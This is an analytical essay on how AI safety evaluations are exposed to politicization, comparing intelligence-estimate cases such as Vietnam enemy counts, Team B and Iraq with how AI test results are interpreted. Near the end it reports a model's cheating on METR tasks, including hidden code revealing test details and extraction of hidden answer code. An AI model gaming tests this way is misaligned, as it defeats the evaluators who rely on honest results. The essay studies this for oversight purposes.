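# Why AI safety evaluation is structurally vulnerable to politicization

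## What does it mean to politicize an AI safety evaluation?

An AI safety evaluation combines testing with expert judgement to find out whether an AI model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. AI companies evaluate their own models before releasing them, and governments and independent organisations evaluate some of the same models. The evaluation ends in a verdict, such as "threshold not reached" or "risk is low", on which leaders then act. The verdict is different from the test results, because if a model solves 14 of 20 hacking exercises, somebody still has to judge whether that is dangerous.

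Politicizing an evaluation means shaping it, or its presentation, to fit what leaders want rather than what the evidence supports. The word comes from the study of intelligence agencies, whose analysts, like AI safety evaluators, give uncertain judgements about danger to people who already have plans. In AI, these leaders include company executives as well as politicians, because executives decide whether to release their companies' models.

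### Definitions from the study of intelligence

The political scientist Joshua Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, defines politicization as "the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences". An estimate is an intelligence agency's judgement about something its analysts cannot observe directly, such as an enemy's intentions. Leaders can apply direct pressure, using an instruction, a threat or a reward to change a particular finding. They can also apply indirect pressure by hinting at the answer they want, which analysts then supply without being asked.

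Pillar's *The Perils of Politicization*, which draws on 28 years at the CIA, divides the subject differently. Sometimes officials mislead the public when they use intelligence to sell a policy, usually by selecting true facts rather than stating false ones. At other times, officials' preferences influence the judgements made inside the agency. Some writers reserve the word "politicization" for the second kind, but both could happen in AI. A developer reports a model's test results and its own safety verdict in a system card. If the chief executive announces that the model "passed" while the system card records serious doubts, that is misleading public use. If staff softened those doubts in the card because they knew the launch date, the preference for launching has altered the judgement.

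Pillar thinks direct pressure, the form of politicization most people picture, accounts for only a small part of it, partly because analysts recognise and resent blatant demands. Analysts are influenced far more by their sense of what leaders would like to hear, which they pick up from speeches and from how their earlier work was received. He also points out that most intelligence judgements are matters of degree, so even a slight influence can shift them. In the same way, the conclusion of an AI safety evaluation could shift from "moderate risk" to "low to moderate" without any sentence in it being false.

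Leaders can also press for alarming findings. Rovner says the Nixon and Ford administrations both pressed for more ominous estimates of Soviet forces and got them. Critics of AI evaluation suspect something similar. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, dismissed one set of tests for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) as "effectively designed to grab headlines". Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that scary findings about new models appeal to the media, which puts pressure on evaluation organisations. These are charges of bias, and they become charges of politicization by leaders only if some leader wanted the alarm. In an interview, SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner uses a broader definition that includes analysts who colour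 findings to suit their own views. Pillar accepts that this happens but thinks it rarer, since objectivity is part of an analyst's professional self-respect.

### What falls outside the definition

Getting the answer wrong does not by itself politicize an evaluation. Neither does a leader talking to evaluators or criticising their work, which Rovner regards as normal and even necessary. He also describes "excessive harmony", in which analysts and leaders share a belief and neither side challenges it, as happened in Israel before the 1973 war. An AI company could make the same mistake without anyone applying pressure if its evaluators and executives all believed in its model.

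Neglect differs from politicization in that leaders ignore an assessment but leave its content unchanged. Cherry-picking means citing only the findings that suit a preferred conclusion. Rovner treats it as neglect if the leader just wants one supporting analysis, and as politicization if the selection signals to analysts which findings are acceptable. Under Pillar's wider definition, a selective citation that misleads the public to win support for a policy would be politicization whether or not it sends analysts that signal.

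Leaders are free to ignore an assessment, but Rovner argues that they may distort it instead because they need it to persuade other people. He expects them to apply pressure when they have publicly committed to a policy and face a domestic group that could damage the policy or their careers. A company that has announced a launch and faces worried regulators is in a comparable position, though Rovner's theory concerns governments and he did not test it on firms.

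Leaders may also accept a risk openly. Pillar writes that policymakers are entitled and even obliged to make their own analysis. A chief executive who reads "high risk", publishes it and releases the model anyway may be reckless, but has not changed the evaluation's finding, and everyone knows whom to blame. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, signatories first determine whether a model's risks are acceptable and then, on that basis, decide whether to proceed. They must also describe whether, and by what process, outside actors such as governments influence the decision to proceed. This requirement does not cover influence on the finding that a risk is acceptable, or influence from a company's own chief executive, who is not an outside actor.

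These things are hard to tell apart in practice because, as Pillar notes, nobody can show what an agency would have concluded under different leaders. Rovner looks first for a paper trail of pressure. Where he finds none, he counts a case as politicization only if several sources corroborate the accusation, analysts suddenly abandoned their usual methods, and the final product hides uncertainty or dissent. The condition about methods is hard to apply to AI because it assumes a settled routine. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the science of evaluation as new and says that the institute routinely revises its approach. A suspicious change of method may therefore look much like an ordinary one.

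### The parties

The developer builds the model and writes the system card. In the United States, the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Abdu and Jacobs observe in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that evaluations seem to offer neutral measurement, while the companies that create AI also play a key role in designing and marketing those evaluations.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a hostile account, names Apollo Research, METR and the AI Security Institute as the most notable. Third-party evaluators work largely on the developers' terms. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that the big AI companies can limit independent evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

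The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building its testing team since November 2023 and has no regulation to enforce. The American institute opened in 2023, also as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department and has a budget of $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British budget. All five big developers voluntarily give it early access to models, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026. That month, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations and explained that developers often provide versions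 with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models do without them.

The institutes answer to political leaders. The White House has also begun to set the terms of testing itself. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models without disclosing the document or the metrics. Company executives have similar authority inside the developer, where they decide on release and employ the people who write the system card.

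### From a question to a decision

Evaluators start with a question about harm, such as whether a model could help an inexperienced person attack critical infrastructure, and trace how a skill the model might have could lead to that harm. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling and considers it essential for turning test results into assessments of risk. Since no one can test for everything, a leader's preferences can affect which risks are tested. Pillar thinks choosing the questions can matter as much as shaping the answers. An executive in a hurry could keep an awkward risk from being tested. A politician hostile to one company could request so many tests of its models that the number of findings alone looked damning.

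The test itself is often a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text in a target computer system. The exercise measures a capability, meaning what a model can do when evaluators work to draw it out. They reword their instructions, train the model further on similar tasks, give it software tools and get round its safeguards. The institute admits that it is still far from being able to claim that it gets as much out of a model as a determined user would. Evaluators' preferences can therefore quietly affect the result through how much effort they make, because those who stop early will truthfully report a lower score.

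The institute describes a pilot scheme with three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Tests with more manual work take one to two weeks, and the deepest tests, which use full teams of experts, can take several weeks. Worrying or surprising findings in a lighter tier trigger the heavier one, so someone has to decide what counts as worrying, perhaps as a release date approaches.

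A capture-the-flag exercise is simple to score because the model either finds the flag or does not. Open-ended answers are harder to score. The institute has an AI model grade them against experts' marking guides, and calibrates those grades against human ones. The choice of what earns partial credit can change a score.

Evaluators then have to interpret the result. They cannot safely let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxies and argue that the proxies resemble the real thing. They compare the score with a baseline, such as the performance of human experts or earlier models, and the baseline depends on choices like how long the humans had and whether they could use the internet. The institute found that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor result in one is weak evidence about the others.

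Some evaluations test a model's disposition rather than its capability. They examine what the model tends to do when it acts on its own, including when it believes that no one is checking. The outcome of a task may reveal little about this disposition. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent booking a flight. Checking that the booking is correct will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

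Evaluators then compare their interpretation with a threshold, which is a level of danger that a developer or government has set in advance to trigger safeguards or a halt. Ideally, evaluators also decide in advance which results would count as crossing it, though this was still a goal when the institute wrote *Early lessons*. Where a threshold consists of words like "significant help to a novice", people's preferences can affect how they read those words or lead them to revise the threshold after seeing the results.

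Someone then writes the verdict. In Pillar's experience, managers question drafts harder and send them back more often when leaders will dislike them. Wording also matters, because "safe, except in these three cases" and "unsafe, except in these three cases" can rest on the same findings and leave opposite impressions. The verdict does not certify that a system is safe, since the institute considers the science too young to give that assurance confidently. Finally, the leader decides whether to release, restrict or halt the system. Preferences are legitimate in that decision, provided that nobody has already written them into the verdict.

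### The argument in four claims

An evaluation is structurally vulnerable to politicization if the fault lies in how it is arranged and would remain even if decent people replaced everyone involved. The argument that AI safety evaluations are vulnerable in this way has four premises. First, test results are often ambiguous enough that competent, honest assessors can reach different verdicts, so a leader can get the preferred verdict without anyone lying. Second, there is no independently known right answer about a model's dispositions to score a verdict against, so a slanted verdict may never be detected. Third, evaluators depend on those they judge for access, money or employment, which gives them a reason to slant their verdicts. Fourth, much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot check how evaluators got from the results to the verdict. If all this is right, leaders' preferences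 can shape verdicts without anyone giving an order and without leaving much trace.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The claim about ambiguity requires that the same results lead competent people to opposite verdicts, close enough to a threshold to change a decision. Showing that the tests are imprecise is not enough. The claim about ground truth requires that later events and better experiments fail to settle what a model was disposed to do, or settle it too late to matter. This claim is weaker for capabilities, because completing a task proves that a model can do it. Dependence is easy to document but proves little by itself. Stronger evidence would be that dependent evaluators report differently from independent ones, or change their reports when a leader's wishes change.

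The claim that secrecy makes evaluations easier to politicize is the one most likely to be backwards. Secrecy may hide pressure, but on Rovner's theory leaders apply pressure to win public arguments, and they can't use a wholly secret finding for that. A public verdict based on secret evidence would help a leader most.

The argument depends most on the claim that the evidence is ambiguous. If the evidence were plain, a leader who disliked it would have to ignore it, bury it or demand an outright falsehood, and Pillar's analysts find that kind of demand the easiest to refuse.

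## When have leaders bent intelligence assessments, and what part did ambiguity play?

The idea that ambiguous evidence lets leaders bend assessments comes from the study of intelligence, which can draw on declassified drafts, cables and memoirs. These records show that leaders bent assessments in several cases, but also that they ignored others that were just as open to dispute, so ambiguity cannot fully explain why leaders bend assessments.

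### Why leaders press analysts they could ignore

Rovner finds politicization puzzling because leaders who dislike an estimate could ignore it. They have their own advisers and foreign contacts to consult, and pressuring analysts can cause a scandal.

He argues that leaders bend intelligence assessments because they need the analysts' support to persuade other people, and he calls this the oversell model. It requires both a public commitment, which makes backing down look weak, and powerful opposition at home, which may come from voters, the legislature, the leader's own party or single-issue lobbies. Under these conditions an unwelcome estimate is hard to ignore, because critics who hear of it will ask why the government is acting against its own experts' advice. If the analysts change their estimate, the leader doesn't have to back down or explain the disagreement.

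Leaders value analysts' agreement because outsiders assume that intelligence agencies know secrets and stay out of party politics. An estimate is most persuasive when it contains no caveats or signs of disagreement, so a leader promoting a policy has a reason to want both removed. Rovner expects leaders to apply direct pressure when their commitment to a policy and the opposition to it are both strong, and to hint when either is weaker. He also notes that the more often leaders use an agency as an advocate, the less people believe in its independence.

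Under Rovner's model, leaders pressure analysts only after committing themselves to a position and only when they face opposition at home. Rovner tests this by comparing cases in pairs. Lyndon Johnson's administration ignored unwelcome estimates about Vietnam in 1964 but forced analysts to change one in 1967. Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford had very different relations with the CIA, yet estimates of Soviet forces became more alarming under both. The American and British governments run their intelligence agencies differently, yet both pressed for firmer judgements about Iraq before the 2003 war.

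### Why analysts give way

The oversell model explains why leaders push better than it explains why analysts yield. Pillar concentrates on the analysts. What they think leaders want influences them because leaders sit at the top of the hierarchy they work in. Displeasing a leader may bring a cutting remark or an accusation of not being a team player. Agency chiefs, who meet leaders face to face, also risk being excluded from the discussions that make their work matter, or losing their jobs.

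Praise also pushes agencies toward what leaders want to hear. Agencies judge their success partly by whether leaders use and appreciate their work, and leaders tend to appreciate work that helps them. An agency can also resist leaders only so often, because each unwelcome judgement makes the next one riskier, and a conspicuous mistake leaves it with less standing to resist.

According to Pillar, John McCone, who ran the CIA under John F. Kennedy, had a draft assessment on Vietnam changed without anyone in the White House having to ask. He had lost standing with the White House because the agencies had wrongly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. A few months later, he received a pessimistic draft about Vietnam that the White House would not have liked. He sent it back and told the analysts to heed officials who were more hopeful about the war, and they revised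 it. After the situation in Vietnam had worsened for several more months, he apologised to the analysts and promised not to do it again.

### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

In 1964 analysts at the Office of National Estimates, which drafted the American intelligence agencies' joint forecasts, challenged the main argument for fighting in Vietnam. They rejected the domino theory, the idea that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours. They also concluded that the communist world was splitting, which made it less urgent to fight every local communist movement. Officials circulated these estimates but carried on as before. Rovner argues that they took no interest because Johnson was then avoiding any firm commitment and few voters cared about Vietnam. Gallup found early that year that only 37 percent of Americans paid more than passing attention to it.

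By 1967 Johnson had committed to a war of attrition, and he faced an antiwar movement, a restless Congress and doubts in his own party. His officials told the public that the enemy would soon lose fighters faster than it could replace them, a moment they called the crossover point. The number of enemy fighters therefore became a measure of whether the policy was working.

During the Vietnam War, the American military command in Saigon put enemy strength at a little under 300,000. At the CIA, an analyst named Sam Adams studied captured documents and came to believe the true figure might be twice as large, which would explain how the enemy kept fighting despite its losses. The command distrusted captured documents and preferred battle reports and interviews with defectors. It also saw no reason to count part-time village militias as soldiers. Adams replied that part-time fighters laid the booby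 traps that caused a fifth of American casualties.

In June 1967 the Office of National Estimates largely adopted the CIA's approach, and its draft gave a total of 460,000 to 570,000. The two sides argued until August, when George Carver, who handled Vietnam for the CIA's director, proposed listing the militias and political organisers separately from the other forces. Both sides then submitted figures.

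| Enemy strength, August 1967 | Military command | CIA |
|---|---|---|
| North Vietnamese troops and the Vietcong's main and local forces | 121,000 | 121,000 |
| Administrative services | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Village militias | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Political organisers | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 431,000 | 491,000 |

The two sides agreed that the militias and the political organisation came to 210,000 people, but disputed whether to count them. Their estimates of everyone else differed by only 60,000. The command's own total was 431,000 with the disputed groups and 221,000 without them, so the choice of whom to count mattered far more than the remaining disagreement about evidence.

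The command went back on the compromise. In a cable, General Creighton Abrams pointed out that the press had a figure of about 299,000 and the command had been "projecting an image of success". He warned that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a much higher total, whatever explanation came with it. Robert Komer, the Johnson aide who ran the programme to win over the countryside, complained that the CIA's count would produce a "politically unacceptable total". When the two sides met in Saigon in September, the command refused to go above 298,000. Carver reported that General William Westmoreland, who led the command, had in effect ordered his staff to stay under 300,000.

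Carver was furious, but he gave way after receiving a cable from the CIA's director, Richard Helms. The final estimate, issued in November, put enemy strength at 223,000 to 248,000. The midpoint of that range is less than half the midpoint in the June draft. The estimate described the militias without giving their number. It excluded them from enemy strength but included them in enemy losses, which made the enemy look close to exhaustion. The CIA recorded no objection in the footnotes, where agencies normally noted their dissent. Westmoreland cited the estimate on television as evidence that the United States was winning, and Helms sent it to every member of Congress.

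James Wirtz, who has studied the dispute, doubts that this was politicization. He considers the CIA's methods shoddy and its figure largely wrong, and he thinks the White House showed patience by allowing months of conferences. Rovner answers that officials who only wanted a sound estimate would have accepted the August compromise. Rovner seems right, because even if Wirtz is correct about the CIA's methods, flaws in those methods would not explain why the command abandoned figures it had submitted a few weeks before.

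Rovner found no evidence that Johnson personally pressed anyone to change the number. But on 6 September, Johnson asked Helms for a list of American achievements in Vietnam, so Helms could tell what the president hoped to hear without being given an order. Helms sent the list three days later, while the Saigon talks were going on.

### Two alarming estimates of Soviet forces

Nixon and Ford wanted analysts to see more danger. In 1969 Nixon was trying to get a missile defence system through a sceptical Congress. His officials argued that a large new Soviet missile, the SS-9, could soon let Moscow destroy American missiles in their silos. CIA analysts doubted both that the SS-9 could do this and that Soviet leaders were set on acquiring the ability. Rovner concludes that the administration pressed the analysts until the estimate reflected its own view. The administration also had the CIA's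 director appear in public beside the defence secretary, so that the two seemed to agree.

President Ford had supported détente, the effort to relax relations with Moscow. Early in 1976 Ronald Reagan challenged him from the right for the Republican nomination, and Ford publicly abandoned the policy. In May he authorised a panel of outside hardliners, known as Team B, to compete with the agencies' own analysts as they drafted the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. His administration went ahead despite warnings that a one-sided panel would distort the estimate. One panel member later recalled that intelligence officers in the air force and at the Pentagon saw the exercise as a chance to get even with the CIA.

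The panel assumed that Moscow was seeking superiority and fitted the evidence to that assumption. It overestimated the accuracy of two Soviet missiles and criticised the agencies for expecting a third, the SS-16, to remain a modest programme. The Soviet Union never deployed it. The panel also misidentified a test site for nuclear-powered rocket engines as one for beam weapons. When it found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, it called the absence hard to understand and suggested it might mean some systems were already in use.

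The official estimate that December was gloomier than earlier ones. Its drafters still doubted that Moscow could achieve a first strike, but they now emphasized a Soviet desire to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Military intelligence agencies added dissents close to Team B's views, and their dissent on Soviet aims was nearly twice as long as the agreed text. Rovner also blames the exercise for later errors. In every annual estimate from 1978 to 1985, even the lowest figure for warheads on Soviet long-range missiles was too high.

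Team B only partly fits the oversell model. Ford had made a public commitment and faced a dangerous opponent, so Rovner's theory predicts direct pressure. But Ford never asked the analysts for a particular finding, and Rovner found no sign that the White House intervened once the exercise had begun. Rovner suggests that Ford privately meant to return to détente after the election and did not want an estimate alarming enough to stop him. This is plausible, but the model doesn't include private preferences, and it is easier to add one to explain a failed prediction than to predict the outcome beforehand.

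### Iraq's weapons

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British leaders wanted firm evidence that the country had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes. Analysts had little. United Nations inspectors had left in 1998, and analysts had since largely inferred what Saddam Hussein was doing from what he had done before. In 2002 members of Congress asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons before voting on whether to authorise war, and the agencies prepared it in a hurry. The estimate was secret, but Pillar says the war's supporters in Congress used it to justify their votes publicly.

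Rovner finds that estimates became more ominous in the second half of 2002, although the agencies had little new information. His two conditions, commitment and opposition, developed in a different order in each country. The Bush administration was strongly committed to war by the middle of 2002 but faced little opposition so soon after the attacks of September 2001. Tony Blair's government faced strong opposition from the start but committed itself later. Rovner says pressure became more direct in both countries once the two conditions coincided. In the United States, it peaked around the congressional vote and again late that year, when officials began to worry about falling public support. The British government published an intelligence dossier, which was unprecedented, to win over the public and its own party.

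Pillar adds a reason why analysts did not question the weapons evidence harder. American officials kept asking for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and analysts spent much of their energy resisting claims of an alliance they did not believe existed. That left them with little will for a second dispute, especially over weapons programmes that almost everyone thought were real. Pillar was the agencies' senior officer for the region from 2000 to 2005, so he knew the work at first hand, but he also had an interest in how blame was divided between analysts and leaders.

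### Whether closeness or dependence explains more

Many intelligence officers have argued that analysts lose their objectivity when they get too close to leaders. Rovner finds that this explanation does less well than his own. It fits Vietnam, where the CIA's director had a cold relationship with Johnson in 1964 but a seat at his most important meetings in 1967. It does not fit Nixon, who despised the CIA and distrusted Helms but still pressured them. The way the agencies were organised also explains little. In the United States it stayed the same between 1964 and 1967, while the White House's behaviour changed. British intelligence works much more closely with ministers than American intelligence does with the White House, yet assessments on Iraq were bent in similar ways in both countries.

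An agency's dependence on a leader's protection also doesn't predict when pressure comes or how strong it is. In 1976, after damaging congressional investigations, the CIA needed the president's protection more than ever. If dependence determined the pressure, Ford should have pressed the agency harder than Nixon had, but he used a less direct method. After September 2001, the American agencies again needed protection more than the British ones did, but leaders in both countries pressed for firmer findings.

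This counts against dependence as an explanation of timing. Analysts worked for the leaders they advised in all six cases, so dependence cannot explain why the outcomes differed, though it may still have been necessary for every one of them. Pillar believes dependence is the root of the problem, because it is difficult to contradict one's boss when doing so makes his political task harder. The two accounts are compatible if dependence makes analysts open to pressure and politics determines when leaders apply it.

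Six cases is also a small sample, and Rovner selected nearly all of them because he believed that politicization had occurred. They can help show what the episodes had in common, but they are less useful for estimating how often committed leaders with powerful critics leave their analysts alone. The CIA directors' personalities are hard to rule out as an explanation, too. William Colby, a career intelligence officer, had deflected the Team B proposal in 1975, and George H. W. Bush, a former party chairman, ran the CIA when Ford approved it. But Reagan's challenge came at about the same time as the change of director, and Rovner admits that nobody can fully separate their effects.

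### What the photographs of Cuba changed

A good test of ambiguity would change only the clarity of the evidence, keeping the leader and the subject the same. Events in Cuba in 1962 came close to this. Kennedy's administration had publicly played down the chance that the Soviet Union would place nuclear missiles on the island, and the heads of the American intelligence agencies then estimated that it probably would not. Pillar treats this as politicization because the agency heads knew that the opposite judgement would have been unwelcome. American aircraft then photographed the missile sites. This news was at least as unwelcome, but the photographs left little room for a more comforting interpretation. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed them to the Security Council to disprove Soviet denials.

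The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the question changed along with the evidence. Before the photographs, analysts had to predict what Soviet leaders would decide. Afterwards, they had to report what was already on the ground. Scholars of intelligence call the first kind of question a mystery and the second a puzzle. Rovner, who takes the distinction from Gregory Treverton among others, explains that a puzzle can be solved with enough information, while a mystery stays open even when analysts have all the relevant data. In AI safety evaluation, whether a model can complete a given attack is closer to a puzzle, while what it would do when it believes no one is checking is closer to a mystery.

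The earlier estimate may also have been an honest mistake. Pillar shows that the agency heads had a reason to prefer the comforting answer, but not that they would have answered differently without that reason.

Forty years later Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, made the case against Iraq in the same Security Council. He had no photographs as plain as Stevenson's. The CIA's director sat behind him, in view of the cameras, and Pillar thinks the agency's visible support was more valuable because the evidence was weak. Someone with authority had to vouch for what the evidence on Iraq meant, whereas the Cuban photographs could persuade people by themselves.

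### Whether ambiguity causes pressure or only permits it

Several scholars link ambiguity to intelligence failures, but not all of them link it to leaders' pressure on analysts. Richard Betts, as Rovner summarises him, argues that warnings of attack often fail because the same evidence supports several interpretations and leaders trust their own. Robert Jervis has shown how people with strong beliefs reshape new information to fit them, or disregard it. Rovner uses both men's work to explain why leaders ignore analysts. He adds that ambiguity lets a leader choose whichever agency's view is most convenient without appearing to cherry-pick. That ought to make pressure less necessary, since a leader who can find a favourable assessment has less need to change the others.

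In Pillar's view, no strong argument favours any answer on most questions that reach analysts, so a faint awareness of what leaders prefer is enough to tip the judgement. His example is an American intelligence report from August 1964. North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, and two days later a second attack may or may not have taken place. Analysts at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had only murky evidence, and an agency historian later called the question an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration wanted there to have been an attack, and the analysts reported one. Congress then passed the resolution that Johnson later used to send large forces to Vietnam. Later research suggests that there was no second attack.

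In SMU's interview, Rovner also says that politicization occurs when an issue is open to competing interpretations, and that leaders would have no reason to turn to intelligence if the answers were obvious. The second point makes it difficult to treat ambiguity as the cause of pressure, because if nearly every question that reaches analysts is ambiguous, ambiguity will be present whether or not leaders pressure them.

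Ambiguity alone did not lead leaders to bend the Vietnam estimates. The 1964 estimates concerned the future of Asia and the unity of the communist world, questions that were very open to interpretation, and the White House let them stand. Between August and September 1967, the military command went from accepting a compromise on enemy numbers to rejecting it, although the evidence was as ambiguous as before. The command changed its position because of the need to protect a public claim. Ambiguity then made the lower number defensible, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a villager who sometimes laid booby traps was a soldier.

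Ambiguity can do more than give leaders an opportunity to apply pressure. Once a leader is committed, weak evidence can add to the motive for pressure, as Powell's speech suggests, because the leader needs the analysts' authority to make up for what the evidence lacks. The quiet influence that Pillar describes hardly needs a motive from the leader. Large assessments contain many smaller judgements by many people, and a known preference can affect each one. Pillar would be surprised if most intelligence judgements escaped this influence entirely. Direct pressure therefore depends on a political reason as well as ambiguity, but ambiguity and a known preference may be enough to tilt judgements gradually without any pressure.

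Leaders can also bend assessments when the evidence leaves little room for interpretation. The military command kept the Vietnamese militias out of the total even though the figures for them were agreed. Team B treated missing evidence as grounds for suspicion.

### Telling pressure from honest error

Ambiguous evidence produces honest mistakes as well as politicized ones, and the two can look identical from outside. When the evidence is evenly balanced between two answers, honest analysts will give the one leaders want half the time. If analysts under pressure always give it, a single welcome verdict only doubles the odds that they were pressured. Five in a row would multiply the odds by 32, but only if the five judgements were independent. Analysts who share a mistaken assumption will repeat the same error without any pressure. The long run of estimates that exaggerated Soviet warheads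 could therefore reflect the effects of Team B, as Rovner believes, or one wrong assumption repeated each year.

Official inquiries into the Iraq intelligence found no pressure on analysts to change their judgements. Rovner rejects that conclusion, and SMU says his book shows that the inquiries in both countries were fundamentally wrong. The disagreement is probably partly about what counts as pressure. Analysts who adjusted a finding without being ordered to will answer "no" if an investigator asks whether anyone ordered the change. Pillar notes that many such adjustments are unconscious, and that analysts hesitate to admit the conscious ones because it seems like admitting a lack of integrity. He also reports that the British government eventually acknowledged that it had improperly mixed policy with intelligence.

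Analysts can also see pressure where there was none. In the 1980s, some CIA analysts accused Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director, of editing their drafts to suit Ronald Reagan's hard line on the Soviet Union. Gates said he was correcting sloppy work. Rovner left the episode out of his study because he could not establish whether politicization had occurred. Without such restraint, no one could refute the theory of silent influence, because complaints of pressure and the absence of complaints would both seem to confirm it.

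On Iraq, Rovner has a stronger argument than the analysts' testimony. The tone of the estimates changed when the politics changed, although the information had not. Analysts had to guess after the inspectors left in 1998, but the estimates hardened only about four years later. Another possible explanation is that the American agencies had been criticized for failing to prevent the attacks of September 2001, and analysts who had just missed one danger might exaggerate the next without any leader wanting them to. This would not so easily explain the similar change in Britain, or a peak around the congressional vote. Rovner conceded in his 2008 thesis that much of the critics' evidence of American pressure was circumstantial and fitted other explanations.

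The Vietnam cases are more convincing because drafts survive. McCone's analysts wrote a pessimistic assessment, which he sent back, and the Office of National Estimates had a figure of at least 460,000 before its argument with the military command began. In both cases historians can see what the analysts thought before anyone objected, and who asked for the change. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be the evaluators' first written verdict, dated before executives saw it, which could be compared with the verdict in the published system card.

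## How can the same AI test results support opposite verdicts?

Honest evaluators could write quite different first drafts from the same results, so even a draft that nobody had altered would not settle what the evidence showed. Each choice they make, from the tasks they set to how they interpret a threshold, can change the verdict without anyone misreporting a result.

### Which tasks to set

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports several hacking tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model when it published the card in July 2026. Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag exercises. Irregular, a security company, gave it 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware, and it solved 19, or about 10%. An official could cite the first result to call the model nearly unbeatable, or the second to call it mostly ineffective.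 An official could also cite the second result as evidence that the model is dangerous, because the 19 successes included serious flaws in widely used systems.

Smaller differences between tasks can also affect results. UK AISI tested Sol on two simulated company networks that the card describes as similar in overall difficulty. Sol completed the attack on one in 7 of 10 attempts. It never completed the attack on the other, which had extra defences such as antivirus software on every machine, but it reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts.

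The format of a question can also change a score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed models' accuracy by 13% to 75%. In another experiment, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

### How hard to push the model

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results from letting models do more computation and resubmit their answers. These are fairly simple ways to raise a score, and the paper describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what more elaborate methods could achieve. Extra computation helped little on one set of medical questions. The study could not determine whether the models lacked the knowledge, the AI grader could no longer distinguish good answers from better ones, or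 the study's own software suited the task badly.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, METR found that on certain tasks the method used to draw out a capability affected results much more than the version of the model did. An executive can therefore present a low score as evidence that the model can't do more, while a critic argues that the evaluators failed to draw out what it can do.

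Evaluators can also overstate a capability. The AI Security Institute warns that this happens when they refine their methods on the same tasks they later use for the test, so it uses separate tasks for each.

OpenAI's system card gives scores at several levels of reasoning effort. This is more informative than a single score, but somebody still has to decide which level a real attacker could afford.

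### Scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve rests on little evidence for the longest tasks. In the version that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

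In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to check its work. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it treated these attempts.

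| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment can be defended. A model that steals the answer has not done the task, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But it might have been able to do the task honestly, so a failure could understate its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing, though it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model for getting the result by any means, as a criminal using it might. But finding a loophole in a test is a different skill from completing several days of programming, and the resulting estimate was far beyond the range in which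 METR trusts its tasks.

An executive who wanted to reassure people could quote the 11.3-hour figure and truthfully add that METR's standard method produced it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that figure roughly on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A politician who wanted to raise alarm could instead quote the 270 hours, which Transformer converts into nearly seven working weeks. Both would omit METR's statement that none of the figures is a robust measurement. Readers could also mistake the seven weeks for the length of time the AI can work independently. A main contributor to the original time-horizon paper had already warned against that reading in a post for METR (2026), which also said that people often overstate the precision of these estimates.

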